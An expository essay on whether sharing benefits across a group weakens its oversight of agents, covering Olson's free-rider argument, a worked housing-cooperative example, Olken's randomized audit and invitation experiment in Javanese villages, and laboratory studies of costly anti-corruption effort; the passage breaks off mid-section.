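# Whether sharing benefits across a group weakens the group's oversight of its agents

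## Why a shared benefit might weaken oversight, and why it might not

In economics and political science, an agent acts on behalf of other people and holds some power that it can misuse. Examples include a town treasurer, a committee that builds a village road, the management of a company, and an AI system that handles an office's purchasing. The people an agent acts for, who receive the gains from its work, are its beneficiaries. They can keep it honest by monitoring and sanctioning it. Monitoring means spending time, money or effort to find out what the agent did. Sanctioning means penalizing the agent for misusing its power, such as through a fine, a complaint, dismissal or a lost vote.

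Much of what agents produce goes to the beneficiaries as a group. Everybody in a village uses the road, for example, and nobody has a claim to a particular part of it. People have long suspected that groups guard badly what they own together, so that an agent who serves everyone at once ends up answering to no one. There are solid arguments for and against this suspicion, and which are stronger depends on details that vary a good deal from case to case.

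In a hypothetical housing cooperative of 500 flats, with one household in each, the residents pay a service charge into a repairs fund and elect a manager, who hires the roofers. The manager and a friend in the roofing trade agree on an invoice that is 10,000 euros too high and split the extra money. Any resident could have checked the invoice by spending an evening with the accounts and asking two rival firms for quotes, but it is unclear whether anyone would have.

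### One evening with the invoices

Suppose that misuse costs the group an amount L, that one person's monitoring lowers the chance of misuse by p, that the monitoring costs this person c, and that n people share the loss equally. The group as a whole comes out ahead whenever

pL > c,

but a member who looks only to her own pocket will monitor only if

pL/n > c.

In the cooperative, L is 10,000 euros. Suppose that a manager who knows somebody reads the invoices is 30 percentage points less likely to cheat (p = 0.3), and that a resident values a lost evening at 50 euros (c = 50). If one resident reads the invoices, the group saves 3,000 euros on average. Her own share of that saving is only 6 euros, so she stays at home, because reading them would leave her 44 euros worse off while her neighbours gained 2,994 euros between them. Reading the invoices would be worth her evening only if the number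 of members, n, were below pL/c = 60.

All 500 households want somebody to read the invoices, and none of them is lazy or indifferent to theft. But each has a diluted stake, meaning that its share of the loss is too small to justify the effort of watching. So each household free-rides, leaving others to do work that it would benefit from anyway.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on this gap. He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act on an interest they all share, even if they agree perfectly about what they want, unless somebody compels them or rewards each of them separately for taking part. His condition for a shared good to be provided is F > C/V for some member, where F is that member's fraction of the group's gain, C is the cost of the good and V is the group's gain. Substituting 1/n for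 F, c for C and pL for V gives the inequality above.

Olson's version is more general because it allows for unequal shares. A landlord who owns ten of the 500 flats bears 2 per cent of any loss. Monitoring saves him 60 and costs him 50, so he reads the invoices, and the owners of the other 490 flats free-ride on his monitoring. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

He also applied the argument to the oversight of agents. The shareholders of a large corporation can legally dismiss its managers, but the typical shareholder owns a tiny percentage of the stock and has no incentive to challenge the management, "however inept or corrupt it might be". He made an exception for the shareholder who wants the manager's job. Similarly, the person most likely to read the cooperative's invoices is probably the neighbour who plans to stand at the next election.

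The idea that group size affects cooperation is much older than Olson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces it to David Hume, who observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. In a group of a thousand, he said, each person will look for an excuse to leave the work to the others.

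Even a group below the threshold may still fail to monitor its agents. In a cooperative of 40, each resident has 75 euros at stake and reading the invoices costs 50, so each would rather read them than leave them unread. But only one reader is needed, and each resident would prefer it to be someone else. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If all n people have the same cost K and benefit U, then in the symmetric equilibrium each volunteers with probability 1 − (K/U)^(1/(n−1)). For the 40 residents, this is about 1 per cent each, which gives a chance of about 34 per cent that anyone reads the invoices.

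*Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) tested this with 252 students in Zurich. One player could steal 50 units from each of the others in the group, who numbered two in some sessions and five in the rest. Any victim could then pay 25 units to recover the money for all of them. Each victim lost the same amount in both group sizes, yet victims acted less often in the larger groups. The theory predicts that each victim's probability of acting falls from 50 to about 16 per cent. *Punishing the individual or the group for norm violation* summarises earlier experiments consistent with this, in which people who judged a wrongdoer as a group punished less severely than people who judged alone.

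In a second version of the game, however, Przepiorka and Diekmann gave one victim a lower cost than the rest, 25 against 35, and without discussion the groups came to leave the work to that person. At first these low-cost victims acted less often in larger groups than in smaller ones, but over the rounds their rate rose to the same high level in both. A cooperative is therefore better off if one member is a retired accountant than if all members find invoices equally hard to read. But she will check them only if doing so costs her less than her share of the saving, which among 500 households is still 6 euros.

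### Punishment is a shared good as well

Suppose somebody reads the invoices and finds the padding. A resident then has to call a meeting, collect signatures, accuse a neighbour in front of a full hall, and perhaps pay a lawyer. All 500 households benefit from an honest successor whether or not they signed anything. The inequality therefore applies again, with the cost of punishing in place of c, and people can free-ride on punishment just as they do on monitoring.

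Researchers call those who do this second-order free riders. They have studied them mostly through the public goods game, in which each player decides how much of her own money to put into a pool that the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. Each player does best by keeping her money, even though the group does best if everyone pays in. In 1986 Toshio Yamagishi gave players the additional option of voluntarily funding an institution that would sanction people, as *An individualistic approach to institution formation* (2014) recounts. Players have the same incentive to let others pay for this institution as they do with the original pool. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015) note in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* that, for this reason, a punishment fund rarely emerged in earlier models with very large populations. In their own model,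 one did emerge once a separate fund rewarded those who paid into the punishment fund.

A group can hand the job to one person and pay her. *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game* (Ozono, Jin and colleagues, 2016) tested this with groups of five players and a leader. After every round, each player could give the leader 20 tokens. The leader could spend tokens on fining anyone she chose and keep the rest. Members contributed more than 80 per cent of what they could in 8 of the 27 groups that paid their leader, and in none of the 18 groups whose leader drew her budget from outside. Average contributions did not differ reliably, because the groups that paid their leader split into very cooperative and very uncooperative ones.

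Ten of the leaders who lived on the players' payments fined anyone who held back from either the pool or the leader, and their groups prospered. Another five fined only players who had failed to pay the leader, regardless of what those players had done for the group. On average, the five earned 42.8 tokens a round more than their followers, while the ten earned 5.2 more. The experiment bears on the cooperative only by analogy, because the wrongdoers were fellow members rather than an official. Still, a paid watcher is another agent with power over the group, so she needs oversight too.

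### Four reasons to expect less oversight

When people say that sharing weakens oversight, they usually mean that it does so by diluting each member's stake. They often confuse this reason with three others, which call for different remedies.

The most important of them is that the group may profit from the agent's wrongdoing. Suppose the manager and the roofer instead claim from the cooperative's insurer for storm damage that never happened. The manager's cut and the higher premiums that follow cost the residents 10,000, the same L as before, but 12,000 of the insurer's money goes into the repairs fund. That 12,000 is an example of shared proceeds of misuse, which are gains from the wrongdoing that reach the beneficiaries themselves. The residents are therefore 2,000 better off with a dishonest manager than with an honest one. An evening spent checking the invoices lowers the chance of the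 fraud by 0.3, so it costs the group 600 on average, in addition to the 50 for the checking itself.

A levy to pay a bookkeeper 50 euros for the evening's work would cost each of the 500 households 10 cents. Under the padded invoice, each household would gain 6 euros from the levy, so it should pass easily. The group wants oversight in this case, and the only problem was that no member would provide it alone. Under the insurance fraud, each household would lose 1.20 euros in expected gains plus its 10 cents, so self-interested members would vote the levy down. They would do so even if the proceeds didn't cover the whole loss, because once the proceeds exceed about 9,833 euros, the remaining loss is too small to justify a 50-euro check.

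The insurer and its other customers lose from the fraud. Olson noted more generally, in a footnote, that a tariff can be a public good to the industry that sought it, while its removal can be a public good to the people who buy the product. Where the proceeds are shared, therefore, getting the beneficiaries to contribute to oversight will not help. The monitor has to answer to someone outside the group, as an external auditor may if the beneficiaries neither choose nor pay the auditor.

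A weak sense of ownership works differently, by leading members to count only part of their real loss. Residents who have paid a service charge every month probably think of the repairs fund as their money. If the fund had come from a city grant, they might regard its theft as the city's loss, although their roof would leak just as badly. If they counted half of their real loss, the threshold in the model would fall from 60 members to 30.

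Some experimental evidence suggests that people punish less when they do not see themselves as the victim. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* reports an experiment in which one player entrusted money to another, who could send back a fair share or keep it all. Onlookers could pay to punish a player who kept it all, but they did so less often than victims did, and spent less on it. A resident who is not bothered by the theft of a grant sees herself as an onlooker. But the experiment varied who the victim was, not where the money came from, so it supports the ownership argument only indirectly.

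Finally, people may not see the loss. Suppose that the manager owes every household a refund of 20 euros and keeps the money. He has again taken 10,000 euros from the same 500 households, but this time each household knows what it was owed and notices that it is missing, so monitoring costs almost nothing. If he instead takes the 10,000 by using thinner roofing felt, no resident is owed a definite sum, and discovering the loss may require a surveyor, who charges 600 euros. The group would still gain 2,400 euros by hiring one, but a member paying alone would gain only if the group had fewer than five members. Officials on village road projects in Indonesia could steal in both ways, from labourers' wages or from building materials, which is one reason an experiment there is so informative.

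*Public Good Provision with a Distributor* (Anwar, Matros and SenGupta, 2022) models an official who receives a common fund and may embezzle any part of it. Citizens complain only if they get less than they expected. If they expect little, the official can deliver that little and keep the rest without drawing complaints. People who expect little from the fund also have little reason to pay into it, so low expectations sustain themselves.

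### Reasons to expect as much oversight, or more

A larger group is more likely to discover a theft by accident. The model covers only deliberate monitoring, but a resident's brother-in-law might work for the roofer, or somebody might see the manager's new car. If each household independently has a 1 in 200 chance of stumbling on the theft, a cooperative of 60 households notices it 26 per cent of the time and one of 500 notices it 92 per cent of the time. This effect depends on the theft being something an ordinary person could notice. If no household can recognise thin roofing felt, 500 households are no more likely to discover the theft than one.

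More people also have a legitimate complaint. In the model of Anwar and colleagues, every complaint penalizes the official, so a large group of disappointed citizens can impose a severe penalty. But the fund in their model grows with the number of contributors, and when everyone pays in, the penalty grows only as fast as the temptation. A larger group would be a stronger deterrent if the prize were fixed, like the manager's 10,000 euros. If each complaint caused him 25 euros' worth of trouble, 100 angry households could not deter him, but 500 could. A more serious limitation is that Anwar and colleagues assume that people who feel cheated want to say so, and therefore that nobody free-rides on complaining. This is plausible for a signature or an angry email, but not for a lawsuit.

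Increasing a group's size can both help and hurt cooperation, even within one model. *Evolution of public cooperation in a monitored society with implicated punishment* (Chen, Sasaki and Perc, 2015) models a rule under which every member of a group pays a fine if inspectors catch any one of them, after which the innocent members may punish the culprit at their own expense. Small and large groups cooperated best in the model, and middle-sized groups cooperated worst. An earlier field study of households under such a rule in a Chinese nature reserve had found that middle-sized groups did best. It would therefore be unwise to assume that a larger group always means weaker oversight.

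Someone who exposes a crooked manager may also earn her neighbours' thanks and respect, which she doesn't have to share with the other 499 households. Olson accepted that such rewards can move people to act for a group, but he thought they work mainly where the members know one another face to face, or where a large group is made up of small ones, as a cooperative is made up of staircases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise cites experiments in which the wish for other people's good opinion weakens as groups grow.

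This may also explain why committees are useful. In a group of 500 that shares losses equally, an audit committee of five bears only 1% of any loss, so being on a small committee doesn't increase a member's stake. But each member will know if another hasn't read the accounts. Company-wide bonuses can create similar pressure, and have sometimes led employees to monitor one another more.

However, punishing a wrong does not always win approval. *Why we don't always punish* reports experiments in which people preferred to deal with victims who let a wrong go rather than victims who punished it, and preferred third parties who punished to victims who did. A resident who may look petty complaining about her own 20 euros may look public-spirited complaining about everybody's 10,000, in which case sharing the loss would make complaining more respectable.

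The remaining reason is that people dislike unfairness and will pay to punish it. *Morality in the anthropocene* describes costly punishment on behalf of others as a tendency found across cultures and in young children, and even claims that people are most punitive when they are only bystanders. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* found the reverse, as described above, but some onlookers in that study still paid to punish unfair players, even when the punishment stayed hidden. The papers disagree about whether onlookers care more than victims do, but not about whether many onlookers care to some degree.

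A resident who cares somewhat about her neighbours may care enough to read the invoices. Reading them loses her 44 euros and saves her neighbours 2,994, so she will do it if she values a euro of theirs at a cent and a half or more of her own. This threshold never rises above 1.7 cents, however large the cooperative grows, because the neighbours' total saving stays close to 3,000 euros.

Olson held that even a wholly unselfish member of a large group would not contribute, because her contribution would make no more perceptible difference than fighting a flood with a pail. That is true of a farmer who cuts his output to raise the world price of wheat, but not of someone who reads a cooperative's invoices and lowers the chance of theft by 0.3, whether the cooperative has 50 members or 5,000. Where one competent person can catch the agent, the conclusion that sharing benefits weakens oversight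 holds only if people are almost perfectly selfish. The conclusion is much safer where oversight takes thousands of small acts, as when a city votes out its mayor, because each vote makes almost no difference.

The effect of a shared benefit on oversight therefore depends partly on whether members share only the benefits of the agent's honest work or also the takings from his dishonesty. It also depends on who can see the loss and whether they think of it as theirs. Monitoring may be paid for by the person who does it, by the whole group through a levy, or by somebody outside, and this matters too. So does who has the power to punish the agent once the misuse comes to light, and what they would lose by using it.

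## Village roads in Java: stolen wages and stolen materials

When the officials in charge of a village road steal a labourer's wages, he loses his own money. When they steal gravel, everyone who uses the road loses a little. If people watch officials less closely when each person has less to lose, villagers should guard the wages more closely than the gravel, even though the same officials handle both. The economist Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) reports a field experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that allows this comparison, though he designed it mainly to test whether government auditors or villagers were better at preventing theft.

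The villages were in East and Central Java and took part in a national development programme funded by a World Bank loan. A typical village received about US$8,800, more than its government's budget for an ordinary year. Every village in the study was about to cover a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel so that people could use it in the rainy season. The villagers elected a team that bought the materials and hired the workers without a contractor. A village could spend any leftover money on another project, so theft came at the village's expense.

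The programme already had some oversight. It paid the money in three instalments, and the team had to explain its spending to an open village meeting before each of the last two. But in villages of about 2,500 adults, only 30 to 50 people normally came, and most of them belonged to the local elite. Government auditors inspected about 4 per cent of projects.

### Audits, invitations and comment forms

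Olken assigned three treatments at random. In 283 villages, the team learned before construction began that the government's audit agency was certain to audit the project and read its findings to a village meeting. He randomized the audits by subdistrict, because officials might otherwise have worried about auditors visiting the village next door.

The other two treatments were meant to help villagers do the monitoring. Olken assigned them village by village, independently of the audits. Villagers in Java consider it rude to attend a meeting without a written invitation, and the village head normally issues the invitations, so he can fill the hall with his supporters. In 199 villages, Olken had 300 or 500 extra invitations sent out before each of the three meetings, enough for about half the households. In another 202, an anonymous comment form came with the invitation. Villagers returned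 the forms to sealed boxes, and a research staff member read a summary to the meeting. In all, 114 villages received no treatment of any kind.

### Digging up the road

When the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points in every road. They measured the sand, rock and gravel in each hole and multiplied by the size of the road. Surveyors collected local prices for each material, and Olken used the median quote. The surveyors also asked workers which tasks people had done for pay, for how long and at what wage. Olken estimated what each road had cost and compared this, item by item, with what the team claimed to have spent. His measure of missing spending is the logarithm of the reported cost minus the logarithm of the estimated cost, which is roughly the percentage missing.

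Some sand blows off the truck even when nobody steals any. To estimate such losses, Olken's staff built four 60-metre test roads, measured exactly what went into them, and checked how much of it the engineers could find afterwards. After allowing for these losses, about 24 per cent of spending was missing on average. If the allowance is wrong, the 24 per cent figure is wrong too, but the comparisons between groups of villages should be more reliable, because the same error would affect them all.

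The labour figures are much noisier than the materials figures. They depend on workers' memories and on assumptions about how much road one person can build in a day. Across villages, the measure of missing wages varied about twice as widely as the measure of missing materials.

### What the treatments did

The table shows how much each treatment changed missing spending on the road, in percentage points. The p-values in brackets give the probability of a difference at least that large if the treatment had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The first column of estimates compares all villages, the second compares only villages that the same team of engineers measured, and the third compares only villages in the same area.

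| Treatment and type of spending | Missing without the treatment | All villages | Same engineers | Same area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits: all spending | 27.7% | −8.5 (0.058) | −7.6 (0.039) | −4.8 (0.123) |
| Invitations: all spending | 25.2% | −2.1 (0.556) | −3.0 (0.385) | −2.6 (0.448) |
| Invitations: wages | 36.9% | −18.7 (0.058) | −21.5 (0.024) | −14.3 (0.098) |
| Invitations: materials | 20.9% | +1.4 (0.725) | +0.8 (0.839) | +0.5 (0.882) |

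Audits cut missing spending by about 8 percentage points, or nearly a third. The estimate is smaller in the last column, partly because that comparison drops every area where auditors visited all or none of the measured villages. When Olken added the culverts and retaining walls the teams built alongside the roads, the reduction was between 8.6 and 9.1 points, with a p-value below 0.05 in all three comparisons. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, since villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than villages they visited only afterwards.

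Invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 15 people, or 40 per cent. Almost all of the newcomers were ordinary villagers, whose number went from 16 to 29. People were also more likely to bring up a problem that might involve corruption. But total missing spending hardly changed. Missing wages fell by between 14 and 22 percentage points, or around half, while missing materials did not change. Since materials made up more than two thirds of spending on the road and unskilled labour only a fifth, the fall in missing wages had little effect on the total.

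The evidence that missing wages fell is not strong. The reduction is significant at the usual level in only one of the three comparisons and marginal in the other two. Olken also noted that it is smaller, and no longer significant, when measured with medians rather than averages, so a few villages with extreme figures may account for much of it. In villages that received comment forms along with the invitations, missing wages fell by 9 to 13 points, but this was not significant in any comparison. When the two kinds of village are pooled, the reduction is 12 to 17 points and is significant in two of the three comparisons.

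The relevant figure for diluted stakes is the gap between wages and materials, which is about 20 points in the first comparison. Its p-value is roughly 0.06 if the two estimates are treated as independent. A sceptic could reasonably call this result promising but in need of replication.

### Forty cents' worth of gravel

If the gap is real, the size of each villager's loss would help to explain it. In an average project, the missing materials were worth a little under $1,000, or about 40 cents for each adult in the village. A thinner road also wears out sooner. Olken estimated that every dollar of stolen materials costs the village $3.41 in lost use of the road, which brings the loss to about $1.30 per adult. A typical person spent $15 a month, so this was not a trivial sum. But if one villager's complaint had a one in ten chance of preventing the theft, she would gain only 13 cents on average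 by complaining, and she would have to accuse a neighbour in public.

The usual way to steal wages was to persuade villagers to work for nothing, as a contribution to the community, and then bill the project as if they had been paid. If this came out, the obvious remedy was to pay the workers. A labourer who spoke up could therefore hope to recover his pay for every day he had worked, without having to share it with 2,500 people.

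About 30 per cent of respondents in Olken's household survey said that somebody in their household had done paid work on the road, so labourers weren't a tiny group. Wages differed from materials because each labourer had a separate claim to a definite amount, while nobody had a claim to any particular cubic metre of rock.

Auditors lose nothing from either kind of theft, so they lacked the villagers' reason to protect wages more than materials. In the simplest comparison, audits reduced missing wages by 7.7 points and missing materials by 7.8. Neither figure is statistically significant by itself, but their similarity fits the idea that invitations protected wages and not materials because of the villagers' stakes, rather than something peculiar to wage theft.

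### Could the villagers simply see the wages better?

A rival explanation is that villagers may have cared just as much about the gravel but could not tell that it was missing. If so, paying people to attend meetings, or otherwise raising their stakes, would not solve the problem.

Olken had two pieces of evidence against this. First, he asked villagers how likely they thought corruption in the road project was. Their suspicions were stronger where the team had marked up the price of materials, but were almost unrelated to how much of the wages was missing. If anything, villagers knew more about theft from materials than theft from wages.

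This is less convincing than it seems, because teams hardly ever marked up prices and instead billed for rock that never reached the road. *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken 2009), a later analysis of the same survey, found that villagers could detect inflated prices but apparently not inflated quantities, and that officials seemed to hide their theft where villagers were least able to detect it. So the survey gives no sign that villagers were better informed about wages, but it also shows that they could hardly detect the kind of materials theft that actually took place.

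The meetings may also have made wages easier to check. A labourer who worked unpaid knows something is wrong when the team reports a wage bill for that work, whereas nobody at the meeting can tell from the accounts how much gravel lies under the road's surface. The survey measured villagers' general suspicions, so it cannot rule out that wage theft became visible once the people who had done the work attended.

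Olken's second piece of evidence concerns labourers from outside the village, who could not attend the meetings. The invitations reduced missing wages by less where more of the workers were outsiders, as one would expect if labourers came to the meetings to fight for their own pay. Olken called the result speculative because he hadn't assigned the outsiders at random. Teams that hire outsiders may differ in other ways, and some might even hire them because they plan to steal. Absent labourers also couldn't tell the meeting what they knew, so the result may reflect the loss of their knowledge as well as their motive.

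The experiment therefore supports the idea that people guard their own money better than shared money, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from the size of the stake and how much from being able to see the loss. In ordinary life, people with a larger stake are often also better able to see the loss. Kahsay and Bulte (2021), in *Internal versus top-down monitoring in community resource management*, ran an experiment with groups of forest users in Ethiopia. Monitoring and punishment from above raised members' incomes and reduced inequality, while monitoring from within the group had no effect on average. Internal monitoring did help in groups where the forest was important to people's livelihoods. This resembles the result for the Javanese labourers, but the comparison between groups was observational, and people who live off a forest presumably see more of what happens in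 it.

### Somebody else's auditor

Villagers who accepted the invitations gave up an evening to protect a road that others would also use. The project paid for the audits, so no villager had to decide whether her own share of the savings justified the expense. Each audit cost $335, plus about $31 worth of villagers' time at the additional meetings, and reduced theft by an estimated $468. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by a research network to which Olken belongs, gives a full cost of about $500, including the economic cost of raising the tax, and a net gain of $245 per village.

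Even so, about a fifth of the money was missing in villages that were certain of an audit. The auditors reported faults in 90 per cent of the villages they visited, but most of the faults were procedural, such as missing receipts or purchases made without written bids. These were suspicious but rarely enough evidence to prosecute.

Much of the punishment was left to the villagers, who heard the audit findings at a public meeting and could vote against the village head. Olken's estimates suggest that audits worked best where the head faced an election within two years, cutting missing spending to about 6 per cent. An outside auditor can check the accounts, but others may still have to act on the findings. A village election makes this easier because it takes place anyway, so nobody has to organise the punishment from scratch.

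### Who handed out the forms

Villagers did watch over the shared part of the road when comment forms reached them through the schools. Olken randomly varied whether schoolchildren carried the invitations and comment forms home or neighbourhood heads, who were affiliated with the village government, handed them out. Total missing spending on the road fell by 5 to 9 points where the comment forms went through the schools, but didn't fall where they went through the neighbourhood heads. The evidence is again mixed, with p-values for the school villages of 0.093, 0.023 and 0.150 in the three comparisons.

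A likely reason is elite capture, in which powerful local people take over a scheme meant for everyone. The neighbourhood heads seem to have given the forms to villagers who already liked the project. On a scale from 0 to 1, the returned forms gave an average rating of 0.43 when the heads distributed them and 0.39 when the schools did, although more money was missing in the villages where the heads distributed them. Fox (2020) notes in *Contested Terrain* that, in numerous studies, aid programmes' attempts to induce participation from above tended to end in elite diversion or capture.

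The result for schools suggests that diluted stakes don't explain everything. Wages were only about a fifth of spending, so even cutting wage theft in half would have lowered the total by only about 4 percentage points. If total missing spending really fell by 5 to 9 points, villagers must have protected some of the materials too.

They may have done so because a comment form is so easy to fill in. Villagers returned about 140 completed forms per meeting, whereas only about one person from outside the elite spoke at an ordinary meeting. A villager with 13 cents at stake won't accuse the road team in person, but she may spend a few minutes on an anonymous form. People seem not to free-ride much when complaining is this easy.

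Although villagers complained, only about 3 per cent of meetings led to serious action, such as demanding money back or replacing a supplier. Adding the comment forms made such action more likely, but it didn't make people more likely to raise corruption. Olken interpreted this to mean that somebody bold, perhaps another member of the elite, usually raised the issue, and that the forms then showed everyone else that others shared their suspicions.

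### Leaving it to the auditor

Nearly half of the villages that received invitations or forms also expected an audit. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalyzed Olken's data to see whether expecting an audit made villagers less inclined to monitor for themselves. They combined the invitations and comment forms into one treatment and focused on the villages where these were distributed through schools.

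The treatment cut missing spending by 8.3 points in villages without an audit but had no detectable effect in villages with one. In the published version, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2025) report that audits made the treatment more than 90 per cent less effective. The invitations and forms alone reduced theft about as much as an audit alone.

If this is right, Olken's averages make community monitoring look weaker than it is, because they include many villages where somebody else was already monitoring the project. But the finding is fragile. The difference between audited and unaudited villages has a p-value of 0.09. When Gonzalez and colleagues counted the culverts and walls as well as the road, or included the villages where neighbourhood heads had handed out the invitations, the p-value rose to between 0.4 and 0.5.

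They also looked at what happened in the meetings, this time for both methods of distribution. The treatment brought in 13.0 additional ordinary villagers per meeting without an audit and 10.5 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clearest contrast was in serious action, which the treatment made 2.1 points more likely in unaudited villages but not in audited ones (p = 0.013 for the difference). Problems in general came up more often only where there was no audit (p = 0.057), but problems that might involve corruption came up more often by almost the same amount in audited and unaudited villages.

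Average attendance by ordinary villagers was similar with and without audits, at 24.5 in audited villages and 23.9 in the others. However, extra invitations raised attendance by less in audited villages. This implies that, where nobody had sent extra invitations, slightly more ordinary villagers came to meetings in audited villages than in the others, perhaps because the audit had made them curious.

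Gonzalez and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that villagers saw little point in watching a team that professionals were about to inspect. In the earlier model, an expected audit lowers p, the difference one person's monitoring makes. Villagers would then be free-riding on the auditor, as they might on one another.

Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Fear of retaliation doesn't easily explain the result, since participation should have risen if the auditors' presence protected people who complained. At a given level of missing spending, roads in audited and unaudited villages were broadly similar, which counts against the idea that villagers held back because they expected a worse road from an audited project. Olken chose the audited villages at random, so they could have been less public-spirited to begin with only by chance. But nobody asked the villagers why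 they held back, so the case for the preferred explanation rests largely on ruling out the others.

Gonzalez and colleagues also calculated that invitations and forms produce a net benefit of $714 per village, almost three times that of an audit. They assumed the scheme costs nothing apart from villagers' time. But Olken's project paid $5 to $8 per meeting for extra snacks alone, and somebody had to print and distribute the invitations and summarise the forms. The scheme would probably still be cheaper than an audit, but its advantage also depends on the fragile estimate of how much theft it prevents.

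### Jobs for relatives

Auditors read the accounts and inspected the road, but they didn't check who had worked on it. Relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in unaudited ones, and relatives of the project head were 14 points more likely. The average likelihood was 30 per cent. Officials who could no longer safely bill for missing rock may have given relatives jobs instead.

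Olken thought nepotism was the more likely explanation, though he acknowledged that officials who expected an audit might have hired relatives because they could trust them to work hard. If officials had only wanted reliable workers, they should also have hired more people with many social ties in the village, and they did not. Officials' relatives were also more likely to hold the better-paid skilled jobs.

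Villagers are better placed than auditors to notice when officials' relatives are hired, and they may lose jobs to those relatives. Gonzalez and colleagues found no increase in the hiring of relatives where villagers received invitations or forms and expected no audit. But Olken found that, across all villages, comment forms led to more jobs for the project head's relatives. Many villagers had little reason to object, because about 30 per cent of the people in the household survey were related to somebody in the village government, so favouritism in hiring could mean work for their own families.

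## A laboratory public sector: who gives up income to curb corruption

Labourers on the Javanese roads had more to lose from stolen wages than from stolen gravel, but they may also have found stolen wages easier to notice. Three laboratory studies, mainly with students, avoided this problem by showing everyone what had gone missing. They show what people will give up to restrain an agent when most of the benefit goes to others. They can't show directly whether sharing weakens oversight, because none of them compares shared gains with gains paid to each person separately.

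### Twelve taxpayers and a formula

Kamei, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *Civic Engagement as a Constraint on Corruption*, put 384 students at two British universities into fixed groups of 12 for 19 rounds. In each round, every student divided 20 tokens between a private business and a public sector. The public sector gave everyone the same benefit, which grew with its funding. It also made the private businesses more productive, as roads and courts do. A token kept in a business earned 6 points if nobody funded the public sector and 18 if everybody funded it properly. The group did best when each member contributed 8 tokens.

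Payment was voluntary for the first four rounds, and contributions fell from 81 per cent of that amount to 34 per cent. After that, anyone who paid less than 8 tokens lost 35 points for each missing token, about twice what they could gain by keeping it. Payments jumped to 8 tokens and stayed there, but corruption could now take up to half of the money the students had paid in.

They could reduce it by giving up income. At the start of each round they had 40 seconds to solve simple puzzles, and they usually managed about four. For each puzzle, a student chose whether to count it as a private task, which earned her 10 points, or as a civic task, which earned her nothing but reduced corruption. If the group did T civic tasks between them, the share of public funding lost to corruption was

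R = 800/(T + 12) − 16.7 per cent.

With no civic tasks, the group loses 50 per cent of its public funding. With 12 tasks, one for each member, it loses 16.6 per cent, and with 36 it loses nothing. The first 12 tasks therefore save about twice as much funding as the next 24. Kamei and colleagues think this is realistic where journalists and campaigners target the biggest and most obvious abuses first.

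### What a civic task is worth

The first civic task raises the earnings of each of the group's 12 members by about 9.6 points, or about 115 in total. The student who does the task gives up 10 points, so she ends up about 0.4 points worse off. In the notation used for the housing cooperative, pL is 115 and c is 10, so a selfish person would do the task only if 11 or fewer people shared the gain.

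Later civic tasks are worth less than earlier ones. In a footnote, Kamei and colleagues consider a student whose 11 fellow members have each done one task. They write that if she does one too, she gains 3.1 points and gives up 10, which leaves her 6.7 points worse off. But 10 minus 3.1 is 6.9. The mistake seems to be in the gain, because their formulas give 3.3 points, which makes the loss 6.7. The task then brings the whole group about 40 points, or about 30 after subtracting the 10 she gives up, rather than the 27 in the footnote. Nothing else in the study depends on this error, but it is a reminder that the study is a discussion paper, which Kamei and colleagues reissued in another series in 2025.

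A self-interested student never does a civic task, whatever the others do. A student who cares about the others has less reason to help as they do more. The formulas imply that she would do the group's first task if she valued a point of theirs at 0.4 per cent of a point of her own, but she would have to value it at 18 per cent to do the twelfth task and 41 per cent to do the twenty-first. In the cooperative, very slight concern for the neighbours was enough because one reader could do the whole job.

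### How much the students gave up

If all the students had been selfish, they would have done no civic tasks, lost half of their public funding and earned about 194 points a round. If each had done three civic tasks, they would have earned about 273. On average they did 1.71 tasks, lost 9 per cent of the funding and earned 263 points.

The game had four versions. The instructions referred to a government, corruption and civic tasks in half of the groups, and used neutral terms such as "loss" and "type A tasks" in the rest. Half of the groups with each wording could also send one another signs of approval.

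| Version | Civic tasks per person | Funding lost | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording, no approval | 1.34 | 12.9% | 259.8 |
| Political wording, no approval | 1.51 | 10.7% | 258.7 |
| Neutral wording, approval | 2.08 | 5.4% | 269.6 |
| Political wording, approval | 1.91 | 7.0% | 265.5 |

Even without approval, the students prevented roughly three quarters of the possible loss. Kamei and colleagues put the figure for all four versions at about 90 per cent, but a remaining loss of 9 out of 50 makes it 82 per cent. The students provided oversight despite their diluted stakes, even though the rules ensured that doing so would never raise their own income.

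Students who read about corruption and civic duty did about as many civic tasks as students whose instructions called them type A tasks, and the difference was not significant. This suggests that the political wording did not lead students to do civic tasks merely to please the experimenters. The wording did affect whether behavior in the game matched political activity outside it. Students who had signed petitions, gone on demonstrations or supported a candidate did more civic tasks than other students, but only when the instructions described the tasks as civic.

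Curbing corruption cost students little. Ten points were worth about 4 pence, so over the 15 rounds with corruption the average student gave up about £1, out of average earnings of £21.40. Students also got faster at the puzzles, from about 3.2 a round at the start to 4.8 at the end, and kept the additional income. Someone who gives up 4 pence for strangers in a laboratory might not give up an evening for them, let alone accuse a neighbour.

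### Why they bothered

A typical group did about 20 civic tasks a round. To do that many while weighing each task separately, students would have had to value the others' points at about 40 per cent of their own. Some people may care that much about strangers, but Kamei and colleagues suggest that many students reasoned differently. A student might ask what would happen if everyone did their part, rather than what one more task would bring her. If every member did three tasks, each would give up 30 points and earn 109 more from the public sector and private business, or 3.6 points for each point given up. Kamei and colleagues call this ratio leverage.

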